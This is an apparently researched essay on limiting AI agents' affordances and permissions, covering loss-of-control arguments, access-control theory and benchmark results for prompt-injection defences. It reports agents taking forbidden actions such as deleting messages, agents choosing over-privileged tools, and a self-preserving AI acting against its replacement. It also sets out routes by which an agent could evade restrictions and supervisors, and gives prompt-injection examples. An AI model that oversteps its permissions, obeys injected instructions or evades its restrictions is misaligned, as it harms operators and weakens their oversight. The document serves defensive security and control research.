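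Other disasters don't need all three. Computer worms with little or no intelligence have caused billions of dollars of damage because they could spread through many networks. Stix and colleagues also allow for "pure malfunctions", in which an AI system in a critical role fails without having a misaligned goal. The premise is therefore plausible for agents that pursue their own ends, but not for every catastrophe involving AI. These exceptions strengthen the case for restricting affordances in particular, since disconnecting a network keeps out a worm even though the worm has no goals to remove.

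The premise is nearly true by definition for affordances, since a system that cannot act cannot do harm. But operators can remove affordances only in Apollo's narrower sense of resources, such as a mailbox. The argument therefore works only if removing resources sufficiently limits what the system can actually do, and most objections to the argument are reasons to doubt that removing them does so.

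### Cutting one condition far enough

Bengio and colleagues state the second premise cautiously, writing that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk. They also accept that all three pillars come in degrees. In the simplest model, the risk is the product of three scores between 0 and 1, one for each pillar, so a zero for any pillar makes the risk zero, and halving an agent's affordances halves the risk. Reality is probably less favourable, because the pillars affect one another. Bengio and colleagues point out that abilities such as persuasion and hacking give an agent more ways to act through people and digitally controlled infrastructure. A more persuasive agent can do more with the same mailbox, so a restriction that was sufficient for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

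Reducing an agent's affordances to zero is also hard, because a system is useful only if somebody reads its output. Suppose the warehouse company takes away its agent's mailbox, payment account and thermostat, and lets it only write a weekly report for the manager. If the report says that the ammonia alarm is faulty and the manager switches the alarm off, the agent has still changed the alarm's state. The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that limits on access have to cover indirect channels like this one, since people and other software can turn outputs into actions.

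A weekly report to one manager is a much narrower channel than a mailbox. The manager can call an engineer before touching the alarm, and the agent cannot try the same story on fifty other people. These limits help when the reader is careful and means well, but not when the reader wants to do harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a question-answering system for help designing a biological weapon.

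The Scientist AI proposal would restrict what the system can output as well as sealing it off. A system that writes free text can choose among thousands of wordings, some more persuasive than others. The Scientist AI would only report probabilities, and each question has a single correct probability given the system's model of the world. If it always gave that number, it could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. In practice it could only approximate the number, which leaves some room for error or influence.

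Publishing an honest forecast can change the likelihood of the event it predicts. If a trusted system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, whereas a published figure of 2% might keep them calm and also prove accurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond that the system can treat publishing a forecast as an action and predict its consequences. When several forecasts would each prove accurate if published, separate code around the predictor chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. The predictor therefore doesn't decide which way the published forecast influences the world, although the forecast still has an influence.

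#### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

Removing goals has a similar weakness. Someone can write a short program that repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next question. The question-answering system has no goal, but together with the program it pursues one for as long as the program runs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. They propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI estimate the probability of harm from each question or answer, and that the system withhold the answer if the estimate is too high. This guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that laws and treaties would be needed as well as technical measures.

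The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues shows how far a guarantee can go here. It proves, under certain assumptions, an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well on the training objective, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The authors have not measured R or C. They argue that R is tiny because a predictor could do great harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after its answers are used.

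The guarantee explicitly leaves out misuse and the safety of any agent someone builds around the predictor. It covers goals that might arise inside the model, but the looping program supplies a goal from outside. Anyone who relies on removing goals therefore also has to control who can query the model and what they can connect it to. These controls are again limits on affordances and permissions.

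#### Access to the internet

Most agents in use are neither isolated nor limited to outputting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating it as a severe restriction when an agent has internet access but no robots or machinery. They cite what human hackers have achieved and note that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. By this standard, an agent with a browser and an email account already has most of the affordances of a chief executive who works remotely, though not the executive's authority.

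However, an operator can give an agent access to only part of the internet. The warehouse agent needs to exchange messages with perhaps thirty suppliers. If its mail server refuses all other addresses, the agent can't email the night watchman, although it could still ask a supplier to pass on a message. Each such restriction narrows the agent's actual scope, though it is hard to calculate by how much.

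### What operators can see and restrict now

Until recently, policies on loss of control focused mostly on dangerous capabilities. Stix and colleagues compared two prominent lists of these capabilities, one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the other in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both include deception, autonomous replication, AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. Only the report includes persuasion and offensive hacking, while the code adds behavioural tendencies such as power-seeking.

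Researchers also disagree about what makes up a capability, such as whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a loss-of-control risk. Companies set different thresholds too. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control. There was also no accepted way to judge a system that fell slightly short on several capabilities, though the combination might be dangerous.

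Affordances and permissions are much easier to inspect, because an operator can usually read them off a configuration page. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a framework based on deployment context, affordances and permissions, applied roughly in that order.

The operator first decides whether the deployment is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and that complexity or lack of time would let one failure set off others. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research as high-stakes, and recommend checking how a failure might spread to connected systems, including those without AI. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

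Next, the operator removes every affordance that the task doesn't require and narrows the rest through permissions. Each permission also makes the agent harder to oversee. For instance, an agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. Finally, the operator repeats these steps at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, uses nearly the same three factors but calls them criticality, access and permissions. It adds that, unlike a customer service chatbot, a system with access to cloud computing may have an opportunity to copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

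#### An experiment on available actions

Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect restrictions to reduce the risk, but no experimental evidence. The closest thing to a direct test is *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent gave five AI models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. They define the "unsafe set", written A_exec \ A_auth, as the actions that an agent can execute but is not authorised to take. For a single step, this set is the difference between the agent's actual and granted scope.

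They varied three things independently:

- *Pressure.* Some agents had an urgent deadline or a similar strain, and others did not.
- *Memory.* Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of what has happened so far. In half the conditions, the summary left out the operator's prohibitions.
- *Opportunity.* In half the conditions, a forbidden action became available partway through, such as deleting messages while sorting a mailbox. A permitted way to finish the task was always open.

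The experiment had 1,200 runs, covering six kinds of task, eight combinations of conditions and five models, with five repetitions of each. Only unauthorised changes that took effect counted as violations, not attempts or stated intentions. When the prohibitions were missing and a forbidden action was available, the violation rate reached 55%. It reached 62% in ten further kinds of task. When no forbidden action was available, there were no violations.

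That zero follows from the definitions, since an agent with no unauthorised action available cannot take one. The informative result is how often the agents took such an action when they could, even though nobody had attacked them, their task was legitimate and they could have finished it properly. An operator who removes the forbidden action does not have to rely on the agent remembering the rule.

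The experiment also produced evidence that instructions can work. When the researchers restored the original prohibitions and left the forbidden action available, the violation rate fell to 0% in 250 runs. In another comparison, the rate was 0% with summaries that kept the prohibitions and 87% with summaries that omitted them. These agents seem to have broken the rules unintentionally, because they could no longer see them. An agent with misaligned goals might ignore the same reminder, which the experiment did not test. The violations would also count as "deviations" in Stix and colleagues' terminology, far less serious than a catastrophe.

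#### How much of the scope is visible

The claim that nobody can yet act on capabilities may be going out of date. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) presents a method for predicting the risk from the AI system itself. The method separates this risk into components, because systems with the same overall score can have very different internal profiles. If such predictions prove accurate, operators could fit restrictions to each model's measured risks instead of restricting every model in the same way. So far the researchers have validated the method only in contained simulations. They explain that a real loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed, when it might be too late.

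The other half of the third premise is true only of resources and permissions, since a list of these does not reveal an agent's actual scope. Restrictions that are possible now also may not last. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen many of them.

### Whether the restrictions hold

Work in computer security often assumes the fourth premise. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access control system for AI agents, treats the agent as untrusted but trusts the software that enforces the permissions. The paper claims only that the agent will stay within its permissions, not that these are wise or that the agent will use them correctly, and it describes access control as "necessary but insufficient" for security. Trusting the enforcing software is reasonable against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a malicious web page, but much less safe against one that can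 find flaws in that software. As Ying and colleagues note, capable agents have already bypassed isolation controls, so the premise is false for at least some weak enclosures.

The most general case against it is in Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. In outline, the argument is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an agent with an imperfect goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, and that enough disruption of this kind would kill everyone. The obvious answer is to restrict what the agent can do. Their premise A4 is that restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, which could get round them in at least four ways:

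- It could act through people, companies or governments.
- It could use tools, copy itself elsewhere or build a successor that the restrictions do not cover.
- It could hack or dismantle the restrictions, which are themselves part of the world it acts on.
- It could do something nobody foresaw, since no one fully understands physics or all the consequences of its known laws.

The agent needs only one of these to work, while the people restricting it have to block them all.

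How much this proves depends on what "sufficiently" means. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, take no position on whether such agents are realistic, and remain agnostic about the hypothesis as a whole. Even if one can imagine, for every restriction, an agent strong enough to defeat it, it doesn't follow that one particular agent can defeat every restriction. An operator who has to secure a warehouse this year is dealing with one particular model, and if that model would need undiscovered physics to open the doors, it poses little threat.

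They also consider what a theoretical model must contain to be informative about A4. To represent the four routes, it would need, respectively, other agents that react flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the modelled world, and effects that the designer did not know about. The thermostat equations have none of these features, so they provide no evidence against A4. Richer models are much harder to analyse, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the question may be beyond current scientific methods. For now, researchers can test particular restrictions against particular agents, but they cannot settle whether A4 holds in general.

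#### Plans that people cannot foresee or recognise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about restrictions but regards unforeseen plans as their central difficulty. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he distinguishes two kinds. Some are plans that humans could not have thought of, so it is impossible to block every route in advance. Others are plans that humans cannot recognise as dangerous even while they are under way, so supervisors watching the agent work would not know to stop it.

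Supervision may also be too expensive to apply to every action, or too slow to stop the bad actions it catches. Suppose supervisors check a random 1% of an agent's actions and always recognise a bad one when they see it. If a theft takes three actions, the chance that they check none of them is 0.99³, or 97%. If it takes 300 actions, the chance is only 5%. A restriction that merely makes a harmful plan longer can therefore make poor supervision fairly good. But if the agent can complete all 300 actions in a minute and the supervisors read the logs the next morning, they will discover the theft too late to stop it.

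#### Redundancy and time

Bengio and colleagues believe that removing one pillar of agency would be enough, but their Scientist AI restricts two, affordances and goal-directedness, in case either restriction is incomplete. If two barriers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both fail together only one time in a hundred. With a capable agent, the failures are probably not independent, because the agent would look for something the barriers have in common, such as an administrator who can switch off both.

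Restrictions may also be worth having for a limited time. Carlsmith considers them most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, that is, vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks. With good countermeasures, some of these systems could be too weak to overpower humanity but still strong enough to help greatly with research on making later systems safe. Carlsmith thinks people will probably need a mature science of controlling AI systems' motivations by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

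Carlsmith does not rule out restricting a superintelligence as well, but expects this to require other AI systems with superhuman abilities that people can trust. Even before superintelligence, it is unclear which systems people could restrict without such help. A system that is mediocre at most things might still, in one field, produce plans that no human can recognise as dangerous. Stix and colleagues likewise recommend their framework for the present and near future, and accept that much more advanced systems might get round it.

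### How restrictions change what is worth trying

A restriction can also influence an agent that has some chance of getting past it. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith compares an AI's choice with that of an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She would gain about ten million dollars, has roughly even odds of success, and would have to live abroad under a false name afterwards. Whether she does it depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how satisfied she is with her current job.

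One can write this as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of success after subtracting her distaste for the things she would have to do, L the loss if she fails, and S the value of carrying on as normal. The theft is worth trying if

p · V − (1 − p) · L > S

Suppose V is 100, L is 60 and S is 10, in arbitrary units. If her chance of success is 50%, the left side is 50 − 30 = 20, which is more than S, so she steals. If better security lowers her chance to 40%, the left side is 40 − 36 = 4, which is less than S, so she doesn't. The break-even point is about 44%. Better security can therefore prevent the theft without making it impossible or improving her character.

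Restrictions on an AI agent can work the same way. Isolation lowers p, and a spending limit lowers V. If the only remaining route requires deceiving people, and training has made the agent averse to deception, V falls further. So a restriction can have some value even if A4 is true and a powerful enough agent could get past it.

There are at least three situations in which this does not help much:

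- *The agent has little to lose.* If L and S are both zero, any chance of success is worth taking. Bengio and colleagues make a related point, that a self-preserving AI which knows a new version will replace it may act against people even without being sure that its plan will work.
- *The agent is overwhelmingly strong.* If it could take over easily by many different routes, p stays close to 1 whichever route an operator blocks. The agent can also pick a route that its scruples allow.
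- *The restriction gets in the way of ordinary work.* This lowers S as well. If the employee's prospects at work get worse and S drops from 10 to 3, the theft is worth trying again even at a 40% chance of success. Similarly, an agent that is meant to keep food frozen, but has no permission to book a repair when the compressor breaks, has more reason to look for a way round its limits.

The last case favours removing options the agent has no legitimate use for, rather than making its task harder. Carlsmith also discusses raising S directly by rewarding cooperation, for example with resources or help on something the AI wants. This is more likely to work on AIs with modest or short-term aims than on those that want as much as possible for as long as possible.

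### Limiting damage whatever its cause

Incentives don't prevent an agent's honest mistakes, but a cap on what it can change still limits the damage. If D is the worst damage possible within the agent's actual scope, no failure can do more damage than D. If the chance of a failure is q, the expected damage is at most q · D. An operator who makes D small enough doesn't need to know q or what causes the failures. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved goal misalignment, so such a cap would remain useful.

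Suppose a warehouse agent can spend up to 5,000 euros a day. Whether it misplaces a decimal point, follows a hacker's instructions or tries to bankrupt the company, it can't spend more than that in a day. But if nobody checks the accounts for 30 days, the total can reach 150,000 euros. A daily limit therefore caps the total loss only if somebody will notice the problem within a known time.

The daily spending limit of 5,000 euros does not cap every kind of damage, either. The agent could stay within it and still buy contaminated peas that make hundreds of people ill. And if 10,000 warehouses use the same model and it makes the same mistake in all of them, they could waste 50 million euros in a day without any of them exceeding the limit. To cap the damage, an operator also has to consider what the permitted changes could lead to, including when many copies fail at once.

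Malice is the hardest of the three causes to address with such limits. A spending limit restrains an outsider who hijacks the agent, but not the company's owner, who can raise it. Limits on what the agent can change also don't help when the harm comes from information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that harmful users can exploit a system with very little autonomy, and that well-meaning users can act on bad advice. If a system that only answers questions explains to someone how to make a weapon, the damage depends on that person's laboratory, money and skill, and restricting the system's own accounts and machines does not reduce it.

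## Permissions and isolation in computer systems

An operator can limit an agent through permissions or through isolation, which makes a resource completely inaccessible to it. Both are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because agents' tasks vary from hour to hour and the text they read while working can change what they do.

### The access matrix

The standard way to write down permissions is the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for every user or program and a column for every object, such as a file or an account. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that object. Here is the warehouse agent's row, turned on its side, next to what its job requires:

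| Object | What the agent may do now | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Read every field | Read product, quantity and expiry date |
| Order database | Read and write any order | Add orders, and change its own until a supplier accepts them |
| Mailbox | Write to any address | Write to the thirty suppliers |
| Payment account | Pay anyone, up to 5,000 euros a day | Pay those suppliers for recorded orders, up to 5,000 euros a day |
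| Thermostat | Set −30 to +10 °C | Set −20 to −16 °C |
| Loading doors | Nothing | Nothing |

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions in the right-hand column. That would stop it from thawing the peas by setting the temperature to +10 °C, and from emailing the night watchman about the doors. The matrix doesn't show that the agent could affect the doors through the watchman, because it records only direct access and the entry for the doors is the same in both columns.

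Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for people and ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which account holders used only 1% of their permissions. The problem is worse for agents, because a fixed set of permissions has to cover every task an agent might get, so it is too broad for nearly all of them. In the paper's example, a coding assistant logs in to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of access token. This gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A token that only allows reading that repository would be safer, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

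There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the warehouse agent has to tell a supplier that an order is cancelled. It could use permission to send an email, or permission to change the order's status on a page that the supplier can see. Either is enough, and neither includes the other. The principle of least privilege doesn't determine which is less dangerous, so somebody has to judge. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published lists of permissions.

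### Authority tokens and the confused deputy

A computer can store the access matrix by column or by row. If it stores the columns, each object has a list of who may use it, and the computer checks the identity of whoever asks. If it stores the rows, each program holds authority tokens, and whoever presents a token gets the access it grants. Both methods store the same information, but they behave differently when one program acts on behalf of another.

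In the *confused deputy* problem, someone tricks a program into using its own authority for them. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the classic example in 1988. A company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

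With authority tokens, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of just its name. The customer had no token for the billing file, so the trick would have failed. The compiler would have used its own token only to write its statistics.

An agent with a mailbox can easily become a confused deputy. The warehouse's suppliers cannot access its order database, but they can email the agent, which has access. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to cancel a competitor's orders and the agent complies, the database receives a valid request from an authorised account. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of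 the person who set the task.

Tokens help less with language-model agents than they did with Hardy's compiler, because the compiler could keep the customer's token apart from its own, while a language model works from one long text in which everything is mixed together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four popular agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Older token systems also rely on each program to look after its tokens and to pass on weaker ones when it delegates. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that nobody should trust a language-model agent to do this, so something outside the agent has to decide which credentials it gets.

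### Five levels of restriction

There are five levels at which an operator can cut an agent's privilege, each of which catches things the others miss:

- *Which tools the agent sees.* The model cannot use a tool that the surrounding software never offers it. The operator can remove the thermostat tool while the agent is answering emails, for example. But this is an all-or-nothing measure, and the agent needs the mailbox to buy peas.
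- *Which calls it makes.* Software between the agent and its tools can check each call just before it takes effect. Surapani and colleagues regard this as the right moment to decide, since the exact action is then known. Many systems skip the check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several agent frameworks, which by default controlled the tools an agent had but did not authorise each call.
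- *With which arguments.* A rule can allow emails only to listed suppliers, or thermostat settings only between −20 and −16 °C. Most of the right-hand column in the warehouse table consists of rules like this.
- *How much data comes back.* A search of the stock records can return three fields about peas instead of the whole customer list. The agent can't leak what it never received. Smaller results also leave less room for hidden instructions.
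- *What it may delegate.* Many agents start sub-agents to do part of the work. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software fixes an upper limit for the whole task before the agent has read any files, and every sub-agent's authority has to come out of that limit. (Longer chains of delegation raise further problems, because permissions that are harmless separately may be harmful together.)

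### Isolation of files and of the network

Checks on tool calls work only if every action passes through them. This is difficult with coding agents because they can usually run shell commands, and a single command can read a file, delete a folder or open a network connection. *Authority Is Not a String* builds on a coding toolkit with four built-in tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. A rule that confines the writing tool to one folder achieves little if the agent can write to other folders with a command. The paper's system therefore also inspects commands and recognises some common ones, but nobody can list everything that a command might do.

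Isolation avoids the need for such a list. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine applies the same limits to everything the agent runs. File isolation typically gives the agent one working folder and hides or write-protects the rest. Network isolation blocks all connections or allows only approved ones.

File isolation and network isolation are each weak without the other. An agent that has no network access but can write anywhere on the disk could change a script that a program with network access will run later, or alter the settings of the isolation software itself. If the agent's files are isolated but the network is open, it could send out everything in its working folder, which may include the data it needs for the task. It could also contact other machines, some of which may accept any request from inside the company. If the thermostat is one of them, isolating the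 agent's files would not protect the peas.

Cutting off an agent's network access completely is often impractical. Coding agents, for example, have to download software packages. A list of allowed sites narrows that access, but data can still leave through an allowed site that accepts uploads.

Vendors have set different defaults for when an agent must ask the user's permission. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes these defaults as of December 2025. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk operations automatically and asked the user before high-risk ones, such as using the network. When users connected Anthropic's Claude to their own tool servers, it showed them the function and arguments of every call and waited for approval, although people quickly tire of such requests.

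General-purpose agents on people's own computers can be more exposed. Pirch and colleagues focused on these and left out coding agents, whose environments are more tightly controlled. They mainly studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that can handle its user's files, emails, calendar and online accounts, and install skills written by strangers. Within months, people had recorded over 100 security vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical.

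Pirch and colleagues also tested three alternatives, including one designed for security and one that wraps an existing agent in an enclosure. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other. Operating systems have long prevented this by running the two separately. Pirch and colleagues expect that such well-known methods would fix many of the flaws they found, but they think some of the agents' abilities remain insecure by design.

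### Predicting what a task needs

Least privilege requires someone to work out which permissions each task needs, and a person can't do this for hundreds of tasks a day. Companies usually assign permissions by role instead, so an accountant has all the access that any accounting task might require. Noyan's September 2026 study tests whether software can read a task's description and predict the permissions needed for that task alone.

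Noyan used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each description had a label showing which of 15 permissions the task required. An agent got a permission only if three checks allowed it: the limit for the agent's department, a classifier that read the task description, and rules derived from company policy that banned certain combinations. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the descriptions and tested on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, as the classifier and gave it six examples.

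| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

Noyan also gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk and measured how much of the total weight each layer removed. The departmental limits alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This is strong evidence that roles are a poor guide to which permissions a single task needs. But the measure also counts permissions that were removed wrongly, so a classifier that refused every permission would score 100%.

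The false refusals are the main obstacle. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. At a refusal rate of 21%, about one task in five would fail or wait for a person. The rules against combinations added nothing measurable while the classifier was working. When the classifier was bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the permissions in three departments but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

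MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, calculates the permissions an agent needs instead of predicting them. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then solves a small optimisation problem to find the least sensitive combination of permissions that covers the plan, treating a permission as more sensitive if it allows more calls. It chooses from the permissions the service offers through OAuth, the standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without knowing the password. The user approves any new permissions, and MiniScope blocks every call outside the approved ones.

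Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on artificial tasks for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the permissions. Commercial models chose the same minimum set as MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models did so in 20% to 34%. MiniScope slowed the agent down by 1% to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

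They then applied the same calculation to real products and found six connections that requested more permissions than they needed. For instance, ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested permissions covering 50 operations when its tools required 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product only let users read them.

MiniScope's guarantee holds even if the agent misbehaves. The formal definition of security that Zhu and colleagues use allows the attacker to choose the model. Like AC4A, though, MiniScope only keeps the agent within the permissions its user has granted, and the agent can still misuse those permissions.

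### Agents facing hidden instructions

None of these results shows how restrictions perform under attack. This is usually tested with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. In its 629 attacked versions, something the agent reads contains an instruction the user never gave, such as to send money to a stranger. Researchers report how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task. The December 2025 MiniScope paper reports no AgentDojo score, but two similar systems have published scores.

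#### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The language model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. These widen what the agent can do, so they need approval.
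3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow to allow messages to that name only. This happens automatically.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send emails, so Progent blocks the attempt.

A separate program, a logic solver, decides whether a change widens or narrows the rules by checking whether the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. Even if the language model is fooled, it can't widen the agent's permissions without approval.

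On the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that it maintained task success. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

The tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. The guarantee about approval therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% figure reflects the quality of the automatically written rules alone. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval, so proper review is more realistic than checking every call.

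#### AgenTRIM

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose et al., 2026) sorts tools by risk instead. Before the agent starts work, the system inventories its tools and by default labels those that change something as high-risk and those that only read as low-risk. As long as the agent asks only for low-risk tools, it can use all of them. If it asks for a high-risk tool, it gets that tool alone, and a second language model approves or rejects the call. This second model receives a summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. If the agent asks for both kinds of tool at once, the high-risk calls have to wait.

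Betser and colleagues compared it with simpler defences under the same conditions, again using GPT-4o:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Choosing a set of tools once, at the start | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| Detector for hidden instructions | 5.0% | 40.6% | 26.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after every call | 11.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
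| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

Surprisingly, the agent completed more tasks when it had fewer tools available, but the restriction is probably not the reason. Repeating the user's request, which restricts nothing, raised task success slightly more than AgenTRIM did. AgenTRIM also gives the agent summaries of its progress through the task, and when Betser and colleagues removed them, task success fell substantially. AgenTRIM took about 1.8 times as long as the undefended agent and cost about twice as much.

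Attacks still succeeded in about 14 of the 629 cases (2.3%), and roughly ten of these came from a single instruction that told the agent to visit a particular website. AgenTRIM classifies visiting a website as reading and therefore as low-risk, so the instruction worked about half the time. Reading can be harmful, as Betser and colleagues acknowledge in the case of medical records. An operator could relabel such tools as high-risk, but labelling every tool that way reduced task success considerably.

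#### What the scores leave open

The two systems' scores are not comparable, even though both teams used the same benchmark and model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases in Shi and colleagues' tests and 24.3% in Betser and colleagues' tests, and other teams have reported 17% and 51%. The two teams also disagree about Progent's effect on task success. Betser and colleagues describe a clear loss, but they took Progent's results from a third paper because they found too little documentation to run Progent themselves.

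A bigger problem is that the attacks are fixed scripts written before these defences existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and repeat whatever works. Against AgenTRIM, an attacker who knew about the website instruction could expect to succeed with it about half the time, so the average of 2.3% would understate the risk for a company that cares about which websites its agent visits. Shi and colleagues did test one attack adapted to Progent, aimed at users who approve things by mistake, and report that Progent still made it much less successful.

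GPT-4o is also an old model, dating from 2024, and attacks often succeed less against newer ones. Only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. Newer models can also do more with the permissions they have, and AgentDojo doesn't measure this.

In all of these attacks, an outsider misleads an agent that is otherwise trying to do its job. An agent with harmful aims of its own wouldn't need a hidden instruction. It might choose damaging actions that the rules permit, or propose a plan that justifies wide permissions. Blocking forbidden calls would work just as well against such an agent, provided it could not tamper with the software, but whether the rules would still be the right ones has not been tested.

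### Agents that choose more authority than they need

Even perfectly enforced rules leave an agent some choice. If the warehouse agent may correct an order either through the ordering form or by editing the database directly, the form is safer, because it checks for mistakes and keeps a record. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to measure which kind of tool agents pick. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards.

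In one scenario, an agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. The standard tools go through the personnel system. One of the riskier tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. To see how agents handle setbacks, the benchmark makes each standard tool fail the first time with a temporary error, but a second try always works.

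Six of the 11 agents tested chose a riskier tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. The paper also reports that general safety training does not reliably carry over to tool choice, and that instructions help only a little after a tool has failed. Further training aimed at early use of riskier tools reduced it substantially.

#### Showing agents the privilege of their tools

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a short label to each tool's description, giving the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models with the labels, with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, with both, and with neither. The table shows six of the models. "Too early" means the agent used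 a riskier tool before it had tried all the standard ones, and "safe" means it completed the task without any riskier tool.

| Model | Too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
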